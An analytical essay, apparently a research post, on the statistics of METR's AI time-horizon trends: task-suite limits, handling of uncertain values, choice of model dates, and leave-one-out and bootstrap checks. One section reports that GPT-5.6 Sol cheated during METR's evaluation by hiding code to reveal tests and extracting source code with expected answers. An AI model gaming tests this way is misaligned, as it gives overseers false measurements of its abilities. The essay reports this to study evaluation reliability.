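Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR has started to use them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents a new round of METR's evaluations of public models. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that are estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one of the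 open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

The 16-hour limit is specific to TH1.1 and may not apply to a suite with longer tasks. However, adding values from a new suite to the TH1.1 trend introduces a second change of suite in the data, this time among the most recent models. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots that show whether tasks that take humans longer are still harder for AI, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

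### When cheating decides the result

A measurement can fail for reasons other than a shortage of long tasks, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its evaluation of 26 June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

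METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gives a horizon of more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. This interval is wide because discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Counting an attempt in which the model cheated as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding it would be harmless only if cheating were unrelated to how well the model would otherwise have done.

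The choice also determines whether Sol counts as a frontier model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the 11.3-hour result as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, so Sol would not count under the record rule. At 71 hours, it would set a new record by a wide margin.

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but it would be circular to pick a value for Sol because it fits the trend and then use that value to estimate the trend.

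### Four ways to treat an uncertain value

The next table lists six models with TH1.1 horizons, five of them below the 16-hour limit. The first four values date from January 2026, before METR corrected its fitting mistake, and the table omits GPT-5.2 and some other models. It is therefore suitable for comparing treatments but not for measuring the current pace of growth.

| Model | Date | Horizon | 95% interval |
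|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 719 min | 5–66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 8 May 2026 (added by METR) | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h |

Four treatments of Mythos Preview give these results:

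| Treatment | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|
| Drop it | 109 |
| Keep it at 16 hours | 114 |
| Treat 16 hours as a lower bound | 107 |
| Keep it and weight all six models by precision | 117 |

**Dropping the model** is simple. *The Customer Is the Builder* drops every model with a measured horizon above 16 hours and finds a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, close to METR's 131. The agreement is weak evidence about the newest models, because the fit excludes any that measured above the limit.

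A cutoff based on measured horizons also creates a bias. Suppose the cutoff is 16 hours, a model's true horizon is also 16 hours, and its measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.69 doublings, about what the interval for Mythos Preview implies. Half the time, the model measures above 16 hours and is excluded. The other half, it stays in, with a typical measured horizon of about 11 hours. The fit therefore excludes strong models when they measure too high but keeps them when they measure too low, which pulls down the recent end of the line and makes growth look too slow. Ending the fit at a date chosen in advance avoids this bias but leaves out the latest period.

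**Keeping the point estimate** slows the fitted growth in this example, even though Mythos Preview has the longest horizon in the table. The line through the other five models reaches 19 hours by 8 May 2026, so an estimate of 16 hours lowers the slope. The true horizon could be well above or below 16 hours. At 55 hours the doubling time would be 87 days, and at 8.5 hours it would be 136 days. Random error would not bias the slope on average over many such models, but the error in a single model at the end of the line can change the slope substantially in either direction.

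Systematic errors can also raise or lower the horizons of the strongest models. Overestimating task lengths raises them, while entering "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 hours lowers them.

**Treating the value as a lower bound** requires censored regression, a method for data in which some values are known only to exceed a limit. Ordinary least squares would penalise the line for passing above 16 hours as much as for passing below. Censored regression instead chooses the line that makes the whole set of observations most probable. Each of the five exact values contributes the normal probability density at its distance from the line. Mythos Preview contributes the probability of a value above the bound:

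P(y > c) = Φ( (a + b · d − c) / σ )

Here c is the log₂ of the bound, a + b · d is the line's value on the model's date, σ is the typical scatter around the line, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is close to 1 when the line is far above the bound, so the model hardly affects the fit, but it is small when the line is below the bound, which moves the fit upwards. In the example the line is only slightly above 16 hours, so the bound still shortens the doubling time by two days.

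This method assumes that the model's true time horizon is at least as long as the lower bound used in the fit. METR's interval for Mythos Preview extends down to 8.5 hours, so the true horizon could be shorter than 16 hours. With 8.5 hours as the bound, the doubling time stays at 109 days, because the fitted line is already far above that bound. Mythos Preview then provides no evidence of a change in the growth rate, which is a fair reading of such an uncertain measurement.

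**Weighting by precision** gives every model a weight of 1/s², where s is its standard error in doublings:

s = log₂(upper end / lower end) / 3.92

The 3.92 is the width of a 95% interval in standard errors. The value of s is 0.37 for o3 and 0.95 for Opus 4.6, so o3 gets nearly seven times as much weight. Opus 4.6 is recent and lies above the line, so reducing its weight lengthens the doubling time to 117 days.

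Giving less weight to models with wider confidence intervals can produce a milder form of the bias that comes from dropping high values. Intervals tend to widen as a measured horizon approaches the limit of what the task suite can measure, so a result that is too high by chance tends to get less weight than one that is too low. This weighting also treats the intervals as symmetric, whereas the one for Opus 4.6 extends about twice as far upwards as downwards on a logarithmic scale.

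Adding GPT-5.6 Sol, dated by METR's report, to the six models can make the problem much worse. In an unweighted fit with Mythos Preview at 16 hours, the doubling time is 132 days with Sol at 11.3 hours, 95 days at 71 hours and less than 79 days above 270 hours. With precision weights, adding Sol at 71 hours changes the doubling time only from 117 to 115 days. The weights work less well for the 11.3-hour value, because its interval of 5 to 40 hours leaves out the uncertainty about how to score cheating.

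Mythos Preview's horizon is best treated as a lower bound, since that is closest to METR's claim. It is better to leave Sol out of the main fit and report the three alternatives beside it. Even with both choices, the fit still depends on Opus 4.6, whose horizon is below the 16-hour limit and would normally be included without question. Using Opus 4.6's private-task horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes lengthens the five-model doubling time from 109 to 131 days, a larger increase than any of the four treatments of Mythos Preview produces.

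## Choosing the date: announcement, release or end of training

A model with a usable horizon also needs a date to be included in the fit. This can be the announcement date, when the developer first tells the public about the model; the release date, when the public can first use it; or the end of training, when the developer has the finished model.

Which date to use depends on the question. A trend fitted to release dates shows how quickly the ability to do long tasks reaches ordinary users, so it suits studies of jobs or misuse by the public. A trend fitted to announcement dates shows how quickly outsiders learn what is possible. It is a poor measure of technical progress because a developer can announce a model before finishing it. The end of training is the right date for studying how fast developers are getting better at building models, or what they can already do with unreleased models.

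The end of training is also the hardest of the three dates to determine. Developers first pretrain a model on text, then train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this second stage could explain the faster growth since 2024, because developers have used it to make models better at taking many actions in a row. The end of pretraining would therefore be too early to use in a trend of time horizons, and the second stage can continue until shortly before release.

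Developers rarely say when a model's training ended. GPT-4 is the best-known exception. OpenAI has said that its training ended in August 2022, about seven months before its release on 14 March 2023. Developers more often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data ends, but this is a poor substitute for the end of training because it can be much earlier. GPT-4's original cutoff was September 2021, eleven months before its training ended.

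### The dates METR uses

Kwa and colleagues date each model by its first public announcement, which they call the release date. Most models are released on the day they are announced, so the wording doesn't affect their dates.

The choice between announcement and release dates matters for o3, which OpenAI previewed on 20 December 2024 and released 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. Read literally, the definition gives the December date, but the list of dates that Ge and colleagues compiled for METR's frontier models uses the release date. The list also uses the release date for o1, 5 December 2024, although OpenAI previewed that model on 12 September, when it released the weaker o1-preview.

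GPT-2 is an exception in the other direction. Its listed date is 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced the model but released only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI released the largest on 5 November that year. If METR tested the largest version, the listed date is an announcement date.

The o3 of December and the o3 of April seem to have been different models with the same name. If so, April is the correct date for the later model whether we use announcement or release, since OpenAI hadn't announced that model before then. METR measured only the April model, and its horizon of 94 minutes may be higher or lower than the December model's.

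Epoch AI's Capabilities Index sensibly combines results only for models that share both a name and a release day, so it keeps the different versions of GPT-4o separate. Under that rule, the December o3 would be a separate model that METR never measured, and its absence would not justify changing the date of the April model.

The rule would also change the six-model example, which dates GPT-4o to its launch on 13 May 2024, although the version METR tested apparently came out that November. Moving GPT-4o to 20 November lengthens the doubling time from 115 to 123 days, because the fitted line no longer has a low point at its early end. The record rule would then exclude GPT-4o. Its nine-minute horizon was a record in May, but by November Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview already had longer horizons.

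### How moving one date changes the slope

In the least-squares formula for the slope, let N be the sum of the products of date and log-horizon differences, and D the sum of the squared date differences:

b = N / D

Suppose an analyst moves model k by δ days, with δ negative for an earlier date. The average date of the n models then moves by δ/n, which changes every model's date difference a little. In the numerator these small changes cancel out, because the log-horizon differences add up to zero. Only the moved model's own term is left:

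N′ = N + δ · (yₖ − ȳ)

In the denominator the change is

D′ = D + 2δ · (dₖ − d̄) + δ² · (1 − 1/n)

and the new slope is N′/D′.

In the six-model example N is 781.3 and D is 89,577. The April date for o3 is 166.2 days after the average date, and its log₂ horizon is 1.572 above the average. Moving it to 20 December 2024 makes δ equal to −117:

N′ = 781.3 − 117 × 1.572 = 597.3

D′ = 89,577 − 2 × 117 × 166.2 + 117² × 5/6 ≈ 62,100

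b = 597.3 / 62,100 = 0.00962 doublings per day

doubling time ≈ 104 days

Both sums shrink because o3 is now closer to the average date. D falls by 31% and N by only 24%, so the line gets steeper and the doubling time falls from 115 to 104 days. No other earlier date for o3 would shorten the doubling time much further. It is lowest when o3 moves back by about 100 days and rises again after that, because a point near the middle of the line has little influence on its slope.

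A delay of 117 days is large compared with the uncertainty in the horizons themselves. At a doubling time of 115 days, it is worth about one doubling. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, says that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which is also one doubling. An analyst unsure which date to use for o3 has an additional error of about the same size. (Doubling o3's horizon and keeping its April date would shorten the doubling time further, to about 95 days, because o3 would still be at the end of the line.)

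These calculations keep the same six models. Under the record rule, a new date can also change which models count as frontier. If o3 is dated to December 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer sets a record in February 2025, because its horizon of 56 minutes is shorter than o3's 94 minutes. If o1 is also dated to its September preview, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't set a record either.

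| Dates used | Doubling time, same six models (days) | Doubling time, only those that set records (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates for all | 115 | 115 (six models) |
| o3 at its preview | 104 | 87 (five models) |
| o1 and o3 at their previews | 103 | 68 (four models) |

The last figure comes from four points over seven months, so it isn't a reliable estimate of growth. It also assumes that the previewed models were as good as the released ones. But the table shows that the date and the selection rule can't be chosen separately. Changing the dates of two models in a fixed set shortens the doubling time by a tenth, and reapplying the record rule afterwards shortens it by two fifths.

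### The stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Two of the oldest points on METR's chart combine the date of one model with the horizon of another. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models by the time METR wanted to test them. Kwa and colleagues instead tested the closest models still available, davinci-002 for GPT-3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for GPT-3.5, and plotted the results at the original models' dates. Their justification is that OpenAI advertises the replacements as performing equivalently.

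The list from Ge and colleagues dates davinci-002 to 28 May 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3. But OpenAI released both stand-ins in the second half of 2023. Using those release dates would remove both points, because GPT-4 was already out and neither stand-in would have set a record.

Using the original dates is the better choice, but it relies on OpenAI's claim of equivalence. If the newer models are better than the ones they replaced, the early points are too high and the fitted line is too flat. An error in a model's log horizon changes the slope by

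error · (dₖ − d̄) / D

The dates of the paper's 12 frontier models are enough to estimate how much using stand-ins for the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 affects the long-run doubling time. If each original had half the horizon of its stand-in, the doubling time would be about 196 days instead of 207. If each had twice the horizon, which is less likely, it would be about 220 days.

The early dates are also debatable. The list dates GPT-3.5 to 15 March 2022, but most people first came across it in ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November of that year. Using the ChatGPT date changes the long-run doubling time by only about two days, because GPT-3.5 is fairly close to the average date of the fitted models. Moving GPT-2's date later by about as much, from its announcement to the release of its largest version, shortens the doubling time from 207 to roughly 193 days, because GPT-2 is the earliest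 model in the fit.

### Why only a changing release lag matters

The release lag is the time between the end of a model's training and its release. If the lag is the same for every model, switching from release dates to end-of-training dates makes every date earlier by the same number of days. The average date shifts by that amount too, so the differences dᵢ − d̄ and the fitted slope don't change.

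A constant lag changes the level of the line but not the growth rate. With a lag of four months and a doubling time of 115 days, developers would always have models with about twice the horizon of the best public ones, which matters to someone asking what AI companies can do today.

A lag that changes over time does affect it. Take two models released 32 months apart, roughly the gap between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose the developer of the first waited seven months to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and the developer of the second waited only two. The second figure is an assumption, not something Anthropic has disclosed. The two training dates are then

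32 + 7 − 2 = 37 months apart

The models are 32 months apart by release date but 37 months apart by end of training. The number of doublings between them is the same, so using end of training makes the doubling time longer by a factor of 37/32, or about 16%. The same adjustment would raise METR's TH1.1 doubling time for models since 2023 from 131 days to about 151. When the lag between end of training and release shrinks, release dates make progress look faster than it was inside the companies.

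The same holds for a whole series of models if the lag changes at a steady rate. If it falls by c days for each day that passes between releases, then

doubling time by training date = (1 + c) · doubling time by release date

In the example, c is 5/32. If the lag grows instead, c is negative, and progress inside the companies is faster than the release dates suggest. If the lag rose from two months to seven over the same period, the doubling time would be about 111 days instead of 131.

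Using a training date only for the models whose developers have disclosed one would be a mistake, because it treats every other model as if its training ended on the day it was released. For example, moving GPT-4 alone to August 2022 lengthens the doubling time since 2023 from 131 to roughly 154 days, assuming that GPT-4 lies on the fitted line.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether using estimated training dates instead of release dates changes their result, as one of several variations listed in an appendix. They describe their results as largely robust to these variations, but they don't report the training dates they estimated or the doubling time they got. They also ran the variations on a slightly different version of the analysis from the one in the paper, with somewhat different human baselines and rules for what counted as success.

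That conclusion is believable for the long-run trend, because a few months make little difference over six years, but it doesn't apply to the shorter windows that people now quote. The next table shows how three of METR's published doubling times would change if the release lag had fallen steadily by five months between the first and last model in each fit.

| Fit | First to last model (months) | Published doubling time (days) | With a lag that fell by 5 months (days) |
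|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to April 2025 (TH1) | 74 | 207 | 221 |
| March 2023 to November 2025 (TH1.1) | 32 | 131 | 151 |
| May 2024 to November 2025 (TH1.1) | 18 | 89 | 113 |

The adjusted long-run figure is well inside METR's interval of 166 to 240 days, but the adjusted figure for the most recent window is more than a quarter longer than the published one. Anyone who uses the 89-day doubling time to describe how fast companies are improving their models is therefore assuming that release lags hardly changed between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5.

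A shrinking lag between the end of training and release can't explain the whole recent speedup. On TH1, METR's doubling time is 196 days since 2019 and 109 days since 2024. If the true doubling time had stayed at 196 days, the lag would have had to fall by about 15 months between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Even if Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 the day its training ended, OpenAI would have needed to finish training GPT-4o by February 2023, before it released GPT-4.

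### When developers choose the date for other reasons

A developer may time a model's release for reasons that have little to do with how good the model is. It might hold back a finished model for safety testing, or because it lacks the computing power to serve customers. A company whose model is barely ahead has a reason to release it just before a rival launches something much better, while the company can still claim the lead. Claude Opus 4.1 held the record for two days before GPT-5 was released, which fits this pattern but doesn't show that Anthropic chose the date for that reason.

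A sceptic can use o3 to argue that such decisions make the whole trend arbitrary. If METR had been able to measure o3 at its preview in December 2024, and it already had a horizon of 94 minutes, the best horizon would have grown from 39 to 94 minutes in the 99 days since o1's preview in September. At that pace, the best model in mid-April 2025 should have had a horizon of about 4.4 hours, but the best model available was still o3, at 94 minutes. People would have concluded that progress was far behind schedule, even though only the date of one measurement had changed.

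The usual reply is that two models are too few to extrapolate from. A company may shift its schedule by a couple of months, and a model may suit METR's tasks or scaffold unusually well, but these effects average out over many models. The six-model example supports this. With o1 and o3 alone, the doubling time is 105 days if both are dated by release, and 12 days if only o3 is dated by its preview instead. With all six models, the same change shortens the doubling time from 115 to 104 days.

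The small scatter around the line also limits how irregular release lags can have been. In the six-model example, horizons typically differ from the fitted line by about 0.26 doublings, which at that pace is worth 30 days. So even if all the scatter came from irregular release dates and none from measurement error, lags would typically vary by only about a month. (The two kinds of error could happen to cancel, but with several models that would take some luck.)

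Random variation of this size has little effect on the fitted slope. If dates are typically off by s, the fractional error in the slope is roughly s divided by the square root of D. With s at 30 days, the error is about 1% for the 12 models in the paper, 3% for the TH1.1 models since 2023 and 6% for those since 2024. Random date errors also flatten the fitted line slightly on average, because they spread the points out horizontally without adding any growth. In the fit to models since 2024, this lengthens the doubling time by about 3%.

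The averaging argument fails when developers all change their behaviour in the same direction. Stronger competition could push every company to release sooner, or safety concerns could make them all wait longer. A gradual change in the lag between the end of training and release changes the slope of the fitted line but adds almost no scatter around it. A good fit therefore can't rule out such a change, and adding more models from the same period doesn't correct the slope.

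Averaging also doesn't help with models that drop out of the fit. Suppose a company finishes training the best model in existence but holds it back until after a rival releases a better one. The first model no longer sets a record when it comes out, so it is left out of the fit, although it would be included if models were dated by the end of training.

### Models without an ordinary release date

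Some models have no public release date because the developer gives access only to selected organisations or does not release them at all. A trend based on public access excludes these models. If developers mostly withhold their strongest models, the public trend will flatten even if progress inside the companies continues at the same pace.

An analyst could date a model with restricted access by its announcement, the first outside customers' access or METR's publication of its result. These dates can be months apart, and a restricted model will often be the newest in the fit and so its last point. The earlier example with Claude Mythos Preview used 8 May 2026, the day METR added the model to its results page. Moving that date two months earlier, while keeping the horizon at 16 hours, shortens the doubling time from 114 to 104 days.

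The release date of the exact version that METR tested is the best default for the main fit. Outsiders can check it, and it doesn't require guessing unpublished training schedules. A restricted model is better placed in a separate trend that dates every model by its first use outside the company. Giving it a substitute date in the main fit would mix two definitions at the end of the trend line, where a difference of a few weeks matters most.

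## Testing how much each model moves the slope

The newest model in a fit often has the least certain date and horizon, and it is also one of the few that can change the slope much. A leave-one-out test measures each model's effect by removing only that model, refitting the line to the others and recording the new doubling time. If the doubling time changes a lot, the trend depends on that model, so its date, horizon and place on the frontier are worth rechecking.

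### How one deletion changes the slope

There is no need to refit the line each time, because a standard formula gives the change in slope when model i is removed:

b − b₍ᵢ₎ = (dᵢ − d̄) · eᵢ / [(1 − hᵢ) · D]

hᵢ = 1/n + (dᵢ − d̄)² / D

As before, b is the slope with all n models, dᵢ the date of model i, d̄ the average date and D the sum of the squared date differences. The new symbols are:

- b₍ᵢ₎ is the slope without model i.
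- eᵢ is the residual, meaning the model's log₂ horizon minus the line's value on the same date.
- hᵢ is the model's leverage. (This is the usual letter for it and has nothing to do with the time horizon h.)

If the result is positive, the slope falls when the model is removed and the doubling time gets longer.

A model's leverage, hᵢ, depends only on the models' dates. If a model's log₂ horizon went up by 1, the fitted line at its date would go up by hᵢ. The first and last models have the most leverage because they are furthest from the average date, and leverage grows with the square of that distance. The leverages always add up to 2, the number of parameters in a straight line, so when one model has more, the others together have less.

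A model has to be far from the average date and also off the line to have much influence on the doubling time. Removing a model that lies exactly on the line leaves the slope unchanged, even if the model is very early or late and so has high leverage. A model at the average date only shifts the whole line up or down, no matter how far it is from the line.

A model with high leverage hᵢ pulls the fitted line towards itself, which shrinks its residual eᵢ. Dividing eᵢ by 1 − hᵢ corrects for this by giving the model's distance from the line fitted to the other models alone. In the six-model example, GPT-4o is 18% below the line fitted to all six models but 33% below the line fitted to the other five.

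### The six-model example, one deletion at a time

For GPT-4o, the date difference is −171.8 days, the residual is −0.287 doublings and D is 89,577. Its leverage is

h = 1/6 + 171.8² / 89,577 = 0.496

and the change in slope is

b − b₍ᵢ₎ = (−171.8 × −0.287) / (0.504 × 89,577) = 0.00109

The slope therefore falls from 0.00872 to 0.00763 doublings per day, and the doubling time rises from 115 to 131 days. The same calculation for every model gives:

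| Model removed | Days from average date | Residual (doublings) | Leverage | Doubling time without it (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 115 |
| GPT-4o | −171.8 | −0.287 | 0.50 | 131 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −133.8 | +0.372 | 0.37 | 104 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | −9.8 | −0.040 | 0.17 | 115 |
| o1 | +34.2 | +0.012 | 0.18 | 115 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +115.2 | −0.180 | 0.31 | 110 |
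| o3 | +166.2 | +0.123 | 0.47 | 121 |

The two models with the largest effect, GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out 38 days apart. Removing GPT-4o, which is below the fitted line, makes growth look slower, while removing Sonnet, which is above it, makes growth look faster. o3 has nearly as much leverage as GPT-4o, but its residual is less than half as large, so removing it adds only six days to the doubling time.

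It would be a mistake to read the range from 104 to 131 days as a confidence interval. Each deletion takes away a sixth of the data and keeps the rest, so the results are bound to stay fairly close to the original. The jackknife, a standard method, turns them into a standard error by scaling them up:

standard error = √[ (n − 1)/n · Σ (b₍ᵢ₎ − b̄)² ]

Here b̄ is the average of the n slopes, each fitted with one model deleted. For the six models, the standard error is 0.00137 doublings per day, or 16% of the slope. A rough 95% interval for the doubling time is 88 to 166 days, about three times as wide as the range of doubling times from deleting one model at a time. The jackknife is only approximate with six points, but the textbook interval of 90 to 158 days is similar.

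### Why GPT-2 anchors the long-run trend

The 207-day doubling time, by contrast, is most sensitive to its oldest models. Most of its 12 models came out within two years of each other, and GPT-2 is more than four years older than the oldest of that group. GPT-2 has a leverage of 0.53, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3 and 0.15 for o3, the newest model. If GPT-2 were one doubling above the fitted line, deleting it would shorten the doubling time from 207 to about 184 days. If o3 were one doubling above the line, deleting it would lengthen the doubling time to about 213 days.

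*Notes on the long tasks METR paper from a HCAST task*, a LessWrong post, includes a very early version of the chart, fitted to models that came out within six months of each other. Extrapolating that fit by just 12 months gave a 95% interval for the time horizon that ran from 30 minutes to two years. According to the post, METR therefore wrote its set of very short tasks so that it could test models older than GPT-4 and cover a longer period.

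A longer period makes the slope more precise because the slope's standard error is the typical scatter around the line divided by √D. That square root is about 299 days for the six-model example and 2,407 days for the 12 models since 2019, so with the same scatter, the long fit's slope error would be about one eighth as large. GPT-2 alone accounts for 45% of the long fit's D.

GPT-2 is the most influential model, but its horizon is also one of the oddest measurements. Kwa and colleagues ran it only on the very short tasks, where it succeeded 40% of the time. They gave it a score of zero on everything else because its context was too short for their scaffold and the much stronger GPT-3 stand-in had scored zero there. They report that leaving out these assumed zeros has a negligible effect. Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, which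 METR's success curve doesn't account for. They say that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and makes no meaningful difference to the results.

A fit that starts in 2024 excludes GPT-2, so the earliest remaining model anchors the slope instead. In the six-model example, that is GPT-4o, with a leverage of 0.50. GPT-4o is a much weaker anchor because it is less than six months from the average date in its fit, while GPT-2 is more than four years from the average date in the long-run fit. An error of one doubling in GPT-4o's horizon changes the six-model slope by 22%, whereas the same error in GPT-2's horizon changes the long-run slope by about 6%.

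### Deleting models from METR's own series

Nobody seems to have published a leave-one-out test of METR's series, which would show how the doubling time changes when a model such as o3 is removed. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the TH1.1 data, uses a leave-one-out score for a different purpose, to compare four possible shapes for the growth curve. The score measures how well each shape predicts data points it wasn't fitted to, and all four do about equally well.

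The 14 record models since 2023 are enough for this test, because a line fitted to their TH1 horizons reproduces METR's doubling time of 165 days. The table lists the eight models whose removal changes the doubling time by more than a day.

| Model removed | Horizon compared with the line | Leverage | Doubling time without it (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | 80% above | 0.45 | 143 |
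| GPT-4 (November version) | 6% above | 0.22 | 164 |
| GPT-4o | 49% below | 0.11 | 171 |
| o1-preview | 25% below | 0.08 | 166 |
| o3 | 28% above | 0.09 | 167 |
| GPT-5 | 17% above | 0.12 | 167 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5% below | 0.18 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% above | 0.18 | 172 |

Removing the first GPT-4 shortens the doubling time by 22 days, while removing any other model changes it by at most about seven. GPT-4o's horizon is about half the fitted value, which puts it further from the line than GPT-4, but it came out closer to the middle of the period and so has a quarter of GPT-4's leverage.

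This table suggests that the oldest model deserves scrutiny as well as the newest, which people tend to argue about. The first GPT-4 has a TH1 horizon of 5.4 minutes, in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons depend most on the shape of the success curve. METR lowered the value to 3.5 minutes in TH1.1. Putting the new value into the TH1 fit shortens the doubling time from 165 to 156 days. Changing the November GPT-4's horizon to 3.6 minutes as well shortens it to 145 days. New measurements of two old models can therefore account for more than half of the difference between METR's doubling times of 165 days on TH1 and 131 days on TH1.1.

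Leverage also helps explain why some results in METR's paper changed much more than others between versions. The long-run doubling time hardly moved, but the doubling time for models from 2024 alone went from 104 days in the first version to 143 in the current one. Kwa and colleagues changed more than the list of models, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of removing any one model. But a fit over a short period should change more than the long-run fit, because it doesn't include GPT-2 to stabilize the slope.

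### Resampling the models instead of the tasks

A bootstrap over models varies several models at once instead of deleting one at a time. The analyst draws n models at random from the original n, putting each one back before the next draw, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. Fitting a line to the drawn models gives one doubling time, and repeating the draw and the fit thousands of times gives a distribution of doubling times.

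For the six-model example, one possible bootstrap draw is GPT-4o twice, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, o1 once and o3 twice. The line fitted to this draw has a doubling time of 101 days. On average, a draw contains only four different models, and about 9% of draws contain neither GPT-4o nor o3. With so few points the bootstrap is crude, and some of its lines are fitted to only two or three different models.

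METR, by contrast, calculates its headline interval of 166 to 240 days by redrawing the tasks and runs while keeping the models the same. In January 2026, METR explained that its intervals show how likely it would be to get the same estimate with an entirely new set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also treat the tasks as a random sample and the AI models as fixed, and their statistical models don't use release dates. Such an interval can be narrow even if the slope depends heavily on one model, because that model is in every redraw.

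Whether to resample the models depends on what the doubling time is supposed to describe. If it describes how fast the record rose between 2019 and 2025, the record-setting models are the whole population, and there is no reason to resample them. But they are only a few noisy signs of the underlying pace of progress, and a slightly different set could easily have come out. Most people who quote the doubling time want to know that underlying pace, often to forecast from it, so they need an interval that includes this variation.

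The models are not a random sample, because METR skips some releases and the record rule filters the rest. A bootstrap over models can show how much the slope varies by chance with the particular releases included, but it doesn't account for how developers and METR select them.

#### METR's sensitivity figure

Kwa and colleagues ran both kinds of bootstrap in the sensitivity analysis of their forecast. For each row of the figure, they randomly changed the data 10,000 times and each time recalculated when frontier models would reach a one-month time horizon.

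| Row in the figure | What changes |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap (tasks) | The selection of tasks |
| Bootstrap (runs) | The selection of attempts at the tasks |
| Bootstrap (models) | The selection of models in the trend |
| Weighting/regularization | Ten combinations of settings for the logistic fit, with and without lower weights for large task families |
| IID baseline noise | Every task length, multiplied by a random factor that imitates the variation in human times |

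Two more rows combine these sources of error, one for the trend since 2019 and one for 2024–2025 alone. In the first version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues write that tasks and runs contribute most of the uncertainty, which means the choice of models matters less. With all these sources combined, the 80% interval for the one-month date is about two years wide.

That is good evidence that the long-run trend does not depend on exactly which models METR tested. It is weaker evidence about recent growth, because the fit since 2019 includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, which stabilize the slope. Each of the 12 models is missing from about 35% of the draws, but GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are all missing together from only about 3%, so nearly every draw has at least one old model to constrain the early end of the line. METR's January 2026 table gives no interval for the doubling times since 2024.

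METR's later *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also calls the task distribution the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of analysis choices, and points out that the published intervals already account for it. But the note is mainly about the horizons of individual models. Much of the error from the tasks cancels out in the slope, so the choice of models accounts for a larger share of the remaining error.

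#### How wide the interval is when models vary

*The Customer Is the Builder* gives some idea of the size of this error for a shorter period. It estimates a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days that probably comes from resampling the models, as its projection bands do. For the same period, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days from resampling tasks.

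The two intervals are almost equally wide, although they seem to describe different sources of error. If those sources were independent, combining them would give an interval of roughly 100 to 185 days. This is probably too wide, because the sources overlap. When METR's choice of tasks favours one model, that model moves away from the fitted line, and the bootstrap over models also includes the resulting scatter. A proper combination would redraw tasks and models together in each round. Still, METR's interval for growth since 2023 is likely too narrow for anyone who wants to estimate the underlying pace of progress.

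### What single deletions miss

Two models can hide each other's influence. In the series since 2023, removing the November version of GPT-4 shortens the doubling time by only one day, so it looks harmless. But that is because the March version is still there to hold the early end of the line in place. Without the March version the doubling time is 143 days, and removing the November version as well brings it down to 131. (Removing both is the same as starting the fit in 2024.)

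The six-model example has a similar pair at opposite ends of the line. Removing GPT-4o alone lengthens the doubling time by 16 days, and removing o3 alone lengthens it by six. Removing both lengthens it by 38 days, to 152, which is more than the sum of about 22 days because the four remaining models span only eight months. The effects of other pairs offset each other. Without GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the doubling time is 110 days, close to the original 115, although removing either one alone has a large effect.

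Checking every pair takes little work, since six models form only 15 pairs and 14 models form 91. In the six-model example, deleting two models gives results from 101 to 152 days, compared with 104 to 131 days when deleting one.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about research experiments with that of human experts, includes a check that removes two models at once. One of its measures, the compute multiplier, appears to have started growing faster at some point, with a doubling time of 2.7 months since then. Without the two newest models, the median doubling time is 3.0 months, and the share of bootstrap draws that show a change of pace drops to 82%, compared with at least 91% in all the other checks. *TasteVal* describes the doubling time as stable across every check, with medians between 2.5 and 3.0 months, but its 95% interval is 1.7 to 5.0 months. The checks show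 that no single choice is responsible for the result, but they don't make the estimate of the doubling time more precise. A leave-one-out table for METR's models has the same limitation.

#### When another model takes the empty place

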